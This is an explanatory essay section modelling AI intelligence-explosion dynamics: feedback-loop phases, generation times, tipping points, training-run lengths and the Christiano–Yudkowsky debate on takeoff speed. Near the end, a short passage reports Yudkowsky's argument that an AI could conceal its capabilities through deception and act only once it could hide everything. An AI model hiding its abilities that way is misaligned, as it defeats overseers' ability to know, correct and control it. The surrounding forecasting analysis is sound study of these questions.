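### From human speed to a plateau

Ord combines a ceiling on capability with a limit on how fast it can grow, and suggests that an explosion might have four phases:

1. Human researchers set the pace, and capability grows exponentially.
2. AI does more and more of the research, so each trip round the feedback loop takes less time and the growth rate climbs.
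3. The trips reach their minimum length, and capability grows exponentially at machine speed.
4. Capability approaches its ceiling and levels off.

Growth is super-exponential only in the second phase. In the third, the growth rate has settled but capability keeps rising. An economist might call this a balanced growth path, though it probably wouldn't feel balanced to people living through it. If each trip doubled capability and the minimum time per trip were a month, capability would rise about 4,000-fold a year.

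In Burtsev's model, acceleration ends when research becomes too hard for the feedback to keep up. In Ord's, it ends when the loop can't run any faster, and difficulty matters only later, as capability nears the ceiling. Shrinking gains from each trip around the loop would suggest that a frontier was close, while steady gains at a steady pace would suggest that the speed limit had come first.

The third phase is the least certain of the four. It requires each trip to multiply capability by about the same factor, which means a growth exponent of 1. Ord finds this quite plausible but says other patterns are possible. If the gains from each trip shrank as research got harder, growth would start to slow as soon as the trips stopped getting shorter, and there might be no steady phase. If the gains grew instead, growth would keep accelerating until it reached the ceiling.

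### New methods can restart growth

A plateau would show only that researchers had nearly exhausted their current methods. Burtsev's frontier is specific to a particular way of doing research, and a new architecture, training method or theoretical insight can move it outwards.

In the weak scenario, when x is 0.95, progress has almost stopped and the reproduction number is below 0.1. Suppose someone then discovers a method that moves the frontier from 1 to 2. The remaining distance jumps from 0.05 to 1.05, hardening falls from 40 to about 1.9, and the reproduction number rises to nearly 1.6. The AI is not yet more capable, but its improvements have begun to amplify one another again. Growth would speed up for a while and then slow as x approached 2. Capability could accelerate and level off several times in this way.

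The plateaus might never appear if new methods came quickly enough. Hardening depends on the distance between x and X, so if the frontier kept pace with capability, hardening would stay constant and the reproduction number would not fall. The outcome then depends on who finds the new methods. If AI is good at refining existing methods but poor at inventing new ones, capability will reach each frontier quickly and then level off until people find the next. If AI is good at both, the plateaus could become very short.

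Burtsev treats jumps in the frontier as outside events and doesn't model how researchers find new methods, so we can't tell from his scenarios how long a plateau would last. The switch to the Transformer would probably count as such a jump, but we can learn little from one example about how often to expect them.

### Could there be a tipping point between two levels?

In Burtsev's model, capability rises at every x below the frontier, so it can settle only at the frontier. The threshold where the reproduction number passes one therefore does not separate two levels at which capability could settle. A temporary halt in research would delay capability's approach to the frontier but would not change where it settles.

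A true tipping point would make temporary events permanent. It is an unstable fixed point with a stable one on either side, so a small push across it sends the system to a completely different level. A simple equation with this property is

dA/dt = A²(1 − A/10) − 0.9A

The speed is zero at A = 0, A = 1 and A = 9. If A starts at 0.9, it shrinks towards zero, and if it starts at 1.1, it grows towards 9. When A is below 1, the loss term, 0.9A, exceeds the gains, so A shrinks. The A² term makes the gains grow more than proportionally, so they overtake the losses at A = 1. The factor (1 − A/10) then limits the gains as A rises, until they equal the losses again at A = 9.

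A steady outside contribution, such as human research, can remove the lower stable level. Adding a constant of 0.1 raises that level to about 0.13 and lowers the tipping point to about 0.86. The two points meet when the constant reaches about 0.21, which is called a saddle-node bifurcation. Above that value they vanish, and A reaches the upper level from any starting point. Near this threshold, a small increase in human research would make a large difference to where capability ends up.

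No published model seems to have derived two stable levels of AI capability from data on AI progress. The main difficulty is justifying a loss term, because training methods, unlike chips, don't wear out. Without a loss, capability might grow extremely slowly at the lower level, but nothing would keep it there.

The economic loop is therefore a more plausible place to look. Jafari and colleagues include an equation in which reinvested returns add to capital, while depreciation and deployment costs reduce it. This equation has a tipping point only if doubling an AI company's capital more than doubles its returns. In that case, capital shrinks below a critical amount and runs away above it. For example, if capital grows by 0.01 times its square each year and loses 10 per cent, the critical amount is 10. There is no stable level above that, though a limit on the supply of chips or customers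 would create one. Jafari and colleagues didn't estimate the critical amount from AI data.

Some models of human skill, which people lose when they stop practising, do have two stable levels. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) assumes that learning requires both practice and some existing skill. In the model, people delegate more when AI is better than they are, and so practise less. As long as the AI falls short of full human skill, there is one stable state in which people keep their skills and another in which they delegate everything and lose their skills.

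Park and colleagues fitted their learning equation to 102 average scores from international school mathematics tests in 15 countries, using internet adoption as a stand-in for delegation. The equation fits well with only three parameters. But the average score across the wealthy countries in the OECD fell gradually, from 500 in 2003 to 472 in 2022, so there was no collapse to test a tipping point against. Their estimate that human skill collapses when AI reaches about 85 per cent of human capability comes from simulations with random disturbances.

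Two other models from 2026 have a similar structure, though neither is about the level of AI capability. In *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression*, people's capacity to adapt has a stable low level, a stable high level and an unstable threshold between them, and enough AI assistance makes the high level disappear. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* also has a stable state that vanishes in a saddle-node bifurcation. If such losses were real, they could affect AI research indirectly, since a lab whose researchers had lost their skills would find it harder to work without its AI.

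Investment could also cycle instead of settling, as knowledge can in Le Van and colleagues' model. In the model in *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026), moderate investment in technology leads to a stable balance with demand. Above a critical rate of investment, that balance becomes unstable and the market swings between boom and bust indefinitely, without any outside shock.

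## What do delays around the loop change?

In a continuous equation such as dA/dt = f(A), each improvement helps with the next one as soon as it exists. In practice, someone has to build the improvement into a new model, then train it, test it and put it to work. The *generation time* is how long one trip round this loop takes. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* borrows the term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

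Some delays are too short to matter. A microphone 30 metres from its loudspeaker feeds back in steps of about a tenth of a second, and a continuous equation describes the rising volume well enough. Delays can matter more in AI research, where the steps can last months or years.

### Growth in steps

A difference equation counts trips instead of tracking every instant:

A(n+1) = A(n) + f(A(n))

In the earlier singular example, dA/dt = A², A starts at 1 and becomes infinite after one year. If gains feed back only once a month, A grows by A²/12 each month and is only 6.9 after 12 months. It reaches 5.9 million after 18 months and 2.9 trillion a month later, but it is finite at every date.

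While the generation time is fixed, no choice of f can make A infinite in a finite time, because each trip adds a finite amount and only finitely many trips fit into any period. A continuous equation with a fixed delay has the same property. If the speed of growth today depends on capability six months ago, then for the next six months it depends only on levels that AI has already reached, so A can't become infinite in that time. The same argument applies to each six-month period after that.

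In the continuous models, growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in finite time only if f(A) is a rather special function, such as A log A. With a fixed generation time, this kind of growth happens whenever f(A) grows more than proportionally with A.

A falling doubling time is therefore poor evidence of an approaching singularity. In the monthly example, A doubles about nine times in the eighteenth month and about nineteen times in the nineteenth, yet each trip around the loop still takes a month. Ord recommends tracking the generation time, because the doubling time depends on both the length of a trip and the size of its gain.

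### What a singularity requires

If trips get shorter, a singularity becomes possible again. Ord proves that it occurs exactly when two conditions hold:

- The generation times add up to a finite total.
- The gains in A add up to infinity.

If the first condition fails, only finitely many trips finish before any given date, and finitely many finite gains can't make A infinite. If the second fails, A stays below some finite level even after infinitely many trips. If both hold, infinitely many trips finish by a fixed date, and A passes every finite level before then.

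Neither condition can make up for a failure of the other. Suppose the first trip takes a year, the second half a year, and the nth 1/n years. These times add up to infinity, though so slowly that 12,366 trips fit into the first ten years, so there would be no singularity even if every trip multiplied A by 2^A. Now let the nth trip take 1/n^1.01 years, which is only slightly shorter, and add just 1/n to A. The times add up to about 101 years and the gains add up to infinity, so A becomes infinite at that date.

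### Solomonoff's example

The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described a simple case in 1985. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years and AI takes over the research behind this trend. When computers become twice as fast, so do the AI researchers, and the next doubling takes half as long. The doublings take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on, for a total of 4 years. Since each doubling adds more speed than the last, both of Ord's conditions hold, and speed becomes infinite after 4 years.

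The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that the speed-up need not be exponential for the total time to be finite. The total is still finite if machines of the nth generation are n² times as fast as the first, but not if they are only n times as fast.

Now suppose that each doubling takes at least three months, perhaps because a factory needs that long to make new chips. The first four doublings take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and 3 months. After that, speed doubles every 3 months, or grows 16-fold a year. Compared with its original level, speed is 32 times higher after 4 years, when it would otherwise have become infinite, and about 540 million times higher after 10 years.

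Growth is steady because each trip around the loop multiplies speed by the same factor, as in the third of Ord's four phases. If each trip instead added a fixed amount to speed, growth would approach a straight line.

Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero, which makes a true singularity unlikely too. Even without one, progress could be very fast. If AI made research ten times as fast and changed nothing else about its course, a decade of progress would take a year.

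### A limit on amplification

Delay also limits how much a lab can gain by doing more research at once. In Burtsev's model, a small extra gain in capability, y, has two effects on later progress. It makes further research harder straight away, and it makes the AI a better researcher after a delay of τ years. Together these give

dy/dt = vh × (R × y(t − τ) − y(t))

The reproduction number, R, is the strength of the feedback relative to the rate at which research gets harder. The speed of progress is v, and hardening, h, is how much harder research gets per unit of progress, so research gets harder at a rate of vh per year. More staff and funding raise v.

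If y grows at a steady rate q, the equation becomes

q/(vh) + 1 = R × e^(−qτ)

When q is positive, the left side is above 1, so e^(qτ) must be less than R, and q must be below ln(R)/τ. Raising v brings q closer to that limit but never past it.

With R = 1.5 and a delay of half a year, the limit is about 0.8 a year:

| vh (per year) | q without delay | q with a half-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.083 | 0.042 | 0.039 |
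| 1 | 0.5 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.80 |

A rate of 0.81 a year multiplies the extra gain by 2.25 each year, because it makes two trips around the loop and each trip multiplies it by 1.5. The first row uses the starting speed and hardening from Burtsev's scenarios, before any feedback. The delay hardly matters there. It becomes important only when research is already very fast, and then shortening the trip helps much more than adding researchers.

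The delay doesn't change the threshold for gains to amplify, because setting q to zero gives R = 1 for any τ. The limit applies only to the extra gain, y. Capability as a whole can still rise quickly for other reasons.

### Work that has to wait its turn

Adding chips or AI researchers can shorten the trip around the loop only so far. In Jones's equation, λ allows for researchers getting in one another's way, but a lab can still progress as fast as it likes by adding enough of them. Trammell (2026) finds this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. However many engineers join a robot factory today, its productivity won't double in the next ten minutes, because they need several rounds of finding, making and testing changes. Similarly, a training run consists of calculations that have to wait for earlier ones. More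 chips let a lab run more experiments at once, but each experiment still has to go through its steps in order.

In Trammell's model, research effort is limited by the scarcer of two things, the supply of researchers and compute and the technology for using them in parallel, such as software that coordinates a team of AI agents. Suppose the conventional model predicts an explosion. If the technology for working in parallel improves at least as fast as the supply of researchers and compute grows, the prediction holds. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than the technological frontier, the explosion comes later. If it improves just fast enough to support exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

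A return to research above one is therefore necessary for an explosion in this model, but not sufficient. Trammell expects automation to bring a large one-time gain in how well research can be done in parallel, since copies of an AI can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment logs. He suggests testing how long such gains last by giving ever larger groups of AI agents the same problem for a fixed time and seeing when extra agents stop helping. This would separate the effects of crowding from those of research getting harder, which are mixed together in historical data.

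### How long does a trip take?

AI research has many loops. Ord roughly estimates that they take from seconds, for an agent that rewrites its own scaffold (the software that gives a model tools and instructions), to decades, for a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest features on today's chips. The fastest loops probably run out of improvements soon if the underlying model stays the same. A better chip design that existing factories can make should arrive much sooner than a new kind of lithography, but a new cutting-edge factory takes four to five years.

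Training a leading model took about three months in early 2025. Based on 38 models, Epoch AI finds that training times for the largest language models have grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. A singularity would require this part of the generation time to shrink towards zero instead.

Training runs probably can't keep getting longer for much longer. A lab that wants the best possible model by a certain date can train for longer if it starts earlier, but it then has to use older chips and algorithms. If these improve at a combined continuous rate g, the effective training from a run of length L is proportional to L × e^(−gL), which is largest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms become three times as efficient each year and that computation per dollar rises 1.35-fold. The best length is then 8.6 months, which training runs would reach around 2027 on the current trend.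 Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *The Longest Training Run*, put the best length below three months for developers who can't upgrade their hardware during a run, but Epoch AI now thinks they can add new chips partway through.

The same formula suggests that training runs would get shorter in an explosion. If algorithms improved ten times as fast, the best length would fall to about a month, because a longer run would be out of date before it finished.

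After the main training run, post-training teaches a model particular skills and behaviour. The length of this stage is less clear. In 2025, Eth and Davidson described it as much shorter than the main run but growing in length and importance. Ord suggests requiring leading labs to report their generation times for both stages.

Release dates are easier to observe, but they measure something else. GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year from March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The Decoder, in *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, reports that the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024 and that models have held it for a median of about seven weeks. Segreto's *The Release Clock* counts flagship releases from seven labs and finds that the average gap between them fell from 38 days in 2023 to 8 days in the first half of 2026. That is still about one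 release per lab every eight weeks, and the count depends on which models one commentator considered flagships.

Much of the shorter gap comes from several labs releasing models in turn. Even a single lab can work on several models at once, so the time between its releases can be much shorter than the time it takes to develop each model. Epoch AI notes that weeks or months often pass between the end of a model's training and its announcement. The lab can use the model for its own research in the meantime, so this wait may delay its revenue more than its research.

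Burtsev assumes a half-year delay, which seems reasonable for a three-month training run followed by testing. If a full trip around the loop took 18 months instead, the limit on amplification at R = 1.5 would fall from 0.81 to 0.27 a year.

### Does training time prevent an explosion?

Eth and Davidson argue that if every new generation of AI needs months of training, this would probably delay an explosion but not prevent it, because labs can use some of their efficiency gains to train faster. If algorithms become 30 times as efficient, for example, a lab could cut training time to a third and still have a tenfold gain left for improving the model. Labs could also rely more on improvements that need little or no retraining, such as better prompts, scaffolds and short post-training runs.

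Davidson estimates the size of the delay in a rough research note, Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). His median estimate is that, once AI research is fully automated, software has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. For the whole cycle to run twice as fast, training time has to halve too. That takes one more doubling of software, which the lab uses to train an equally capable model with half the compute. The pace then doubles after every six doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20 per cent longer. The growth exponent p falls from 1.2 to about 1.17, which is still above one.

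Retraining has a larger effect when acceleration would otherwise be very fast. If the pace would otherwise double with every doubling of software, retraining would make it double only with every second doubling, and p would fall from 2 to 1.5.

This calculation assumes that training runs have been getting shorter as progress speeds up. Davidson also simulates a more sudden start, in which software progress is already about ten times as fast as today but training runs are still long. The table gives the months from full automation to the singularity in his model.

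| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

If a training run takes 100 days, retraining makes the explosion take more than three times as long. Davidson concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months unless training runs get shorter beforehand or labs find large gains that don't need retraining.

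Some of this slowdown comes from splitting compute between training and research, rather than from waiting. The simulations with retraining give half the compute to each, while those without it give all of it to research. Halving research compute would by itself roughly double the time, which accounts for most of the difference in the 30-day column. A lab that could train with a smaller share of its compute would lose less time.

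Eth and Davidson qualify their own argument by noting that methods that avoid long training runs might fail or soon stop producing gains, and that it might be impossible to keep shortening training while also improving models quickly enough. The extra efficiency also saves time only if training can run in parallel, and Trammell's point about sequential calculations puts that in question.

Even if training time eventually reached a minimum, growth could keep accelerating for a while. As each model trained, a growing workforce of AI researchers could prepare bigger improvements for the next one. Ord's theorem would rule out a singularity, but the gains from each trip around the loop could still grow until research became too difficult or AI approached a ceiling.

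### Overshoot

Delay can also make a quantity miss a level at which it would otherwise settle. The standard example is a difference-equation version of logistic growth:

x(n+1) = x(n) + r × x(n) × (1 − x(n))

The fixed point is x = 1, and r sets how strongly x responds to being away from it. When x is close to 1, each step multiplies the gap by 1 − r. With r = 0.5, the gap halves at each step and x approaches 1 smoothly. With r between 1 and 2, x alternates between the two sides of 1 but gets closer each time.

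With r = 2.3, each step multiplies a small gap between x and 1 by −1.3, so x moves away from 1. Starting at 0.9, it goes to 1.11, 0.83, 1.15 and 0.75, and ends up alternating between about 1.18 and 0.69. It settles at 1 only if it lands exactly there. In the continuous logistic equation, x approaches 1 smoothly for any positive r.

Construction delays can lead developers to build more compute than customers need. Suppose customers need 100 data centres, only 50 exist, and each takes three years to build. If developers respond to the shortage by ordering 50 more every year, they will have ordered 150 by the time the first ones open, and the total will eventually reach 200. They could avoid this by counting the data centres already under construction, though that is harder when competitors keep their plans secret.

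Longer lead times also make forecasting errors more expensive. If a developer expects demand to double every year but it grows by only 50 per cent a year, an order that arrives after six months is about 15 per cent too large, and one that arrives after three years is more than twice as large as needed. If, as Epoch AI estimates, each tenfold increase in a lab's compute adds about a year to the lead time, these mistakes will get larger as investment grows.

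If investors expand in steps, as Epoch AI expects, their response will be weaker, which corresponds to a smaller r, and overshoot will be less likely. Lead times alone therefore can't show whether the market will cycle. The booms and busts in *Toward a new AI winter?* follow from the equations of the paper's model, and applying them to AI requires evidence of how strongly investors respond to shortages and gluts.

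The analogy has other weaknesses. The equation pulls x toward a fixed level, while demand for compute has been growing so fast that it might absorb a glut within a year or two. The fall from 1.18 to 0.69 would mean losing over 40 per cent of all chips in one step, but owners don't throw chips away when prices fall, so new orders would probably swing much more than the amount of compute in use.

Algorithms would not get worse in a bust, but the loop could still slow down if labs lost access to new chips and the money to pay researchers. Labs that survived, though, might be able to rent idle chips cheaply and run more experiments than before.

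## Does market competition make takeoff gradual?

The models discussed so far mostly treat AI research as a single project. In practice, several companies compete to build and sell better AI, and some researchers expect this competition to prevent sudden jumps in capability. They argue that if an improvement is valuable, somebody will already be selling a slightly worse version of it.

The best-known argument of this kind comes from the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*. It runs roughly as follows:

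1. A slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build, so it becomes possible first.
2. A slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI would be almost as valuable.
3. Firms competing for profit will notice this and build the worse version as soon as they can.

Extremely powerful AI would therefore arrive in a world that slightly weaker AI had already transformed, and the last step would be small. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the essay passage by passage, including its calculation about investors. If a project can raise some sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been worth raising half as much for an AI that would only transform the world, because that AI would earn enormous profits during those six months.

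The economist Robin Hanson defended a similar view in 2008 against Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could destroy humanity. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, in which many people improved many technologies over decades and each invention made others possible. Yudkowsky expected AI to go from roughly human level to vastly superhuman in anywhere from a few hours to a few years.

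Christiano made his view testable by predicting that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output now grows about 3 per cent a year, doubling about every 25 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19 per cent a year, and doubling in one year requires 100 per cent. He put the chance of a fast takeoff at about a third.

### A gradual start can still lead to a runaway

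Christiano's "slow" takeoff is an explosion by most people's standards. In a later discussion, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky considered a case in which AI output doubles every year until AI takes over the research, after which the next doubling takes six months and the one after that takes three. If doubling times kept shrinking this way, they would lead to a singularity. Competition affects how smoothly growth enters this phase, but it does not determine whether research gets harder faster than AI gets better at doing it.

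Takeoff starts smoothly because AI's contribution to research is added to people's. Suppose AI contributes an eighth as much as people do, and its contribution doubles every year. Total research output rises by 11 per cent in the first year, then by 20, 33, 50 and 67 per cent. AI overtakes people after three years, but output doesn't jump at that point. If AI's contribution doubled every week instead, the same changes would take five weeks. The argument for a gradual takeoff therefore depends on AI's research ability improving at something like today's pace until it matches people's.

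Christiano expects a gradual takeoff. He guesses that the time AI systems would need to set off an intelligence explosion without human help halves each year. Getting from a two-year system to a two-hour one would then take 13 years, so the slower system would have finished long before the faster one existed. Yudkowsky agrees that the two-year system comes first, but not that it comes more than two years earlier. Ajeya Cotra, another AI researcher in the discussion, suggested that they disagree about the first system able to improve itself at all. Yudkowsky expects the required time to drop from infinity to something short when that system arrives, while Christiano expects it to drop to something long and then keep shrinking.

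### Small changes with large effects

Yudkowsky mainly objects that smooth improvement in a technology needn't produce smooth improvement in what it can do, or in its effects on the world. He compares self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each neutron produces on average slightly fewer or slightly more than one successor. If a reactor starts with a million neutrons, an average of 0.999 successors per neutron leaves about 45 after 10,000 generations, while an average of 1.001 leaves about 22 billion.

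The comparison leaves out the generation time. Neutron generations last a small fraction of a second, so 10,000 of them pass quickly. At a factor of 1.001, doubling takes 693 generations, which is nearly 350 years if each generation is a half-year cycle of AI development. Burtsev notes that a research system just past the threshold may at first be hard to distinguish from one accelerating for ordinary reasons. Crossing the threshold would look sudden only if the factor kept rising quickly afterwards or the cycle became very short.

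Yudkowsky's favourite example of a rapid rise is human evolution. Chimpanzees share most of the design of the human brain but have less than a tenth of humanity's effect on the world. Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a few simple changes could greatly improve abilities that had never been under much selection pressure. He argues that AI companies deliberately look for useful abilities and would find such changes early. Yudkowsky accepts that the process is different, but thinks the example still proves that small changes to a mind can produce a very wide range of skills. Both can be right, because the example shows that such changes exist but not how likely companies are to miss them.

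Computer Go is a better test, since people were trying to improve it. Programs had been gaining roughly 200 Elo points a year before the AI company DeepMind entered the field. Christiano estimated that DeepMind's AlphaZero was about 3,200 points stronger than the best program of 2012, which amounts to 16 years of progress at the earlier rate in about five years. After allowing for extra hardware and flaws in the ratings, he guessed that it was ten years ahead of the trend. He attributed the jump to how little effort had gone into Go before DeepMind assigned a large team to it. Yudkowsky suspected that people had found a measure that made the result look predictable in hindsight, though Christiano's data on the earlier trend predated AlphaGo.

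This explanation supports the market argument only if AI as a whole has no neglected areas. Christiano says that individual projects will often make sudden gains by adopting a method they had missed, but that the leading projects have already found the easy improvements. In another exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky offered a possible counterexample from an area where DeepMind had made a substantial effort. EfficientZero had reportedly learned Atari games from only 100,000 frames of play.

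### How often has technology jumped?

The research group AI Impacts looked for jumps in the histories of dozens of technologies by comparing advances in measures such as ship size, bridge length and explosive power with the earlier trend. Its 2020 summary counted ten advances that were each clearly worth more than a century of earlier progress, including the first nuclear weapons, and 53 that were smaller or less certain. These counts don't measure how often jumps occur, because AI Impacts chose many of the cases after people suggested them as likely jumps. Large jumps are probably rarer among technologies in general.

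Researchers disagree about what we can learn about AI from such histories. In a further discussion by Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Carl Shulman, who also studies AI risk, argued that when thousands or millions of people were contributing, good ideas have rarely been concentrated in a single breakthrough. He said that AI's contribution to AI research can produce very fast growth on its own, so an unprecedented leap in algorithms at the same time would be a "separate, additional miracle". Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, objected that the size of steamships has no bearing on whether some undiscovered algorithm can reason like a scientist, because that is a fact about computation.

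Bensinger is right that ships can't show whether the algorithm exists, but they provide some evidence of how often people trying hard to improve something miss a huge improvement for years. The weight this evidence deserves depends partly on which measure should be smooth. The Wright brothers' aeroplane flew when earlier machines had not, but it did little for travel, and the cost of flying a passenger one mile fell over decades of further work. In Cotra's account of Christiano's view, AI's equivalent of that first flight has already happened, with systems such as the 2012 image-recognition network AlexNet, and AI is now in the long period of improvement. Yudkowsky thinks the equivalent is still to come.

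### Do firms see it coming?

The third premise requires companies and investors to recognise a valuable improvement before it arrives. Yudkowsky doubts they will, because even financial markets react late. In September 2021, share prices fell sharply over the troubles of the Chinese property company Evergrande, weeks after he had read about them. He thinks markets were also late to react to Covid and the mortgage crisis. Financial markets have far more participants than AI development does, and trading a share is much easier than building a frontier model.

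Christiano pointed out that the market had drifted down 2.5 per cent over two weeks before falling another 1.5 per cent, which looks partly gradual. In any case, his argument depends on enough money going into improvements that nobody can get far ahead, not on perfect foresight. He expected investment in AI to reach trillions of dollars, at which point a newcomer could no longer do what DeepMind did in Go. He said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if total spending on AI research leapt from $100 billion to $1 trillion in one year, because such a surge would allow sudden gains.

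### Overhang

An overhang could also produce a jump. An overhang is a stock of compute or methods that builds up unused under a constraint and becomes usable quickly once the constraint is lifted. Suppose the compute a lab could devote to training doubles every year, but a rule holds its training runs at their present size for four years. When the rule ends, the lab can make its next run 16 times as large. Capability then rises in one step by roughly as much as four years of normal scaling would have added.

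Yudkowsky describes a case in which the missing piece is an algorithm. Researchers combine the components of general intelligence on ordinary hardware and find that the system keeps improving as they add chips. If the world already has 100 times as many chips as the system uses, they can make the system 100 times as large without waiting for new factories. Training can also leave an overhang. If a model takes 50,000 chips to train and each copy needs five to run, the lab can run 10,000 copies as soon as training ends.

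Competition normally keeps overhangs small, because a company that leaves chips or a useful method idle loses to one that doesn't. It can't do so when everyone faces the same constraint or nobody knows the method exists. Christiano allows for this kind of exception in his own argument. He thinks a sudden takeoff is very likely if people are unable or unwilling to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day become willing.

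An overhang by itself raises the level of capability but not its long-run growth rate, as in the earlier example of a company that doubles its research input overnight. Growth stays faster only if the jump takes AI past a point where it can sustain its own acceleration.

### The economy may notice late

Christiano's test uses world output, which AI could leave almost unchanged until very late. Yudkowsky expects growth to stay near 5 per cent a year until an AI destroys humanity, partly because he thinks regulation will keep weaker systems from having much effect, while a much stronger AI would not need permission. For example, an AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day saves almost no time if approval takes years. Similarly, a car that drives itself well in 99 per cent of situations is worth little if nobody may use it on public roads.

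Christiano and Cotra reply that an explosion would begin, not in housing or medicine, but in chips, data centres, robots, factories and logistics, where companies can often adopt AI without asking a regulator or persuading the public. Christiano also thinks it unlikely that every country would refuse to allow this. Yudkowsky partly agrees. If compute production made up 2.5 per cent of world output and then quadrupled, he would count that as part of an explosion, even though total output would rise by less than 10 per cent.

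*Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, makes a broader case against relying on GDP. It argues that the most important date for people trying to influence AI is the one after which they no longer can, and that this date could come before output accelerates. GDP growth also doesn't show whether the world has early warnings, public awareness of the danger and several competing projects, all of which a "slow takeoff" supposedly guarantees. These could all be present when growth is ordinary and absent when it is rapid.

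In his debate with Yudkowsky, Christiano defends economic measures on the grounds that money is the only general way to tell whether an advance matters without arguing over each case. That is a reason to look at AI revenue and investment, which respond sooner than world output. He also accepts that one extreme scenario is coherent, though unlikely. In it, AI replaces human researchers almost perfectly and software accelerates before the physical economy changes. This resembles the earlier case of AI that gets much better at AI research than at other jobs.

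An AI could hide its progress from every economic measure through deception. Yudkowsky argues that an AI able to conceal 95 per cent of what it was doing would not act, because it would expect to be caught, whereas one that could conceal everything might act at once. A small gain in ability would then cause a large change in behaviour. Competition would not make that change gradual, because the companies would not know what their AIs could do.

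### What interest rates imply

If investors expected AI to transform the economy soon, it should show in the price of borrowing. The reasoning starts from a standard formula for the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation:

r = ρ + θg

Here g is the expected growth of people's consumption, ρ is their impatience, and θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them as they get richer. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, so lenders demand a higher interest rate. With ρ at 1 per cent and θ at 1, growth of 2 per cent gives a rate of 3 per cent, and growth of 30 per cent gives 31 per cent. A 5 per cent chance each year that everyone dies also raises the rate, by about five percentage points, because people have less reason to save if they may not live to spend the money.

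Long-term interest rates combine the rates expected over many years. If investors foresaw ten years of 2 per cent growth followed by twenty years of 30 per cent growth, a 30-year bond would have to pay about 22 per cent a year in real terms. In *AGI and the EMH* (2023), Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish applied this reasoning to actual rates, including those on inflation-protected government bonds, and found that real rates at 30- to 50-year maturities were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was further off than many researchers believed, or the market was making a very large mistake.

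The forecast from bond prices reflects only what investors know about AI, and few of them had studied it closely. Investors who do expect an explosion may also be unable to move the price. They could borrow heavily at the low rate and spend the money now, but banks limit lending against a future they don't expect. They could bet that bond prices will fall, but they might go bankrupt before other investors changed their minds, and they could never collect if the explosion killed everyone. Christiano and Yudkowsky had the same trouble with their own bets, because several of the events they disagreed about would come too late for either to enjoy the winnings.

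Christiano's argument about products could hold even if the bond market is mistaken. Interest rates reflect what savers worldwide expect decades ahead, whereas a company only needs to see that customers would pay for a better model next year.

### Competing labs can amplify one another

Competition may stop any one company from jumping ahead while still accelerating the whole field. Burtsev extends his model to several labs that learn from one another's work. Each lab has its own reproduction number, and improvements from other labs add to its feedback. The network's reproduction number is the dominant eigenvalue of the matrix of these effects, the same quantity used to combine the software and compute loops.

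Suppose, with invented figures, that three identical labs each have a reproduction number of 0.7. If the labs were isolated, the effects of an improvement would fade. If each lab also receives 0.2 from each of the other two, the network's number is 0.7 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.1, and improvements grow as they circulate, even though no lab's own number exceeds 1.

Burtsev compares three ways of organising research, starting from his weak-amplification scenario. The times are for whichever lab or bloc gets there first.

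| | Closed labs | Open ecosystem | Global competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction numbers within labs or blocs | Leader at 1.00, others below 1 | All below 1 | All below 1 |
| Sharing of improvements | Weak | Strong | Uneven between blocs |
| Research effort | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Feedback delay (years) | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Years to AGI | 10.4 | 9.75 | 8.97 |
| Years to superintelligence | 16.5 | 12.6 | 13.4 |
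| Gap in years | 6.1 | 2.8 | 4.5 |

Global competition reaches AGI first because it has the most research effort. Its network number is about 1.15, but improvements take a year to feed back. The open ecosystem has a third less research effort but reaches superintelligence sooner because its labs share much more of what they learn.

All the figures are illustrative, and because effort, delay and sharing change together, the table can't show how much each one contributes. Burtsev also treats sharing as a pure gain, but in a real market, a lab might put less effort into research if rivals could copy its work at once. These choices don't affect the central result that measuring each lab's feedback separately could miss an acceleration across the field as a whole.

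### The record since 2023

Christiano's expectation that heavy investment would prevent long leads has held up fairly well among publicly released models. Since GPT-4 lost its year-long lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the typical lead has lasted about seven weeks. But labs can keep stronger models to themselves before release, and Yudkowsky was always concerned about a prototype that nobody had yet sold.

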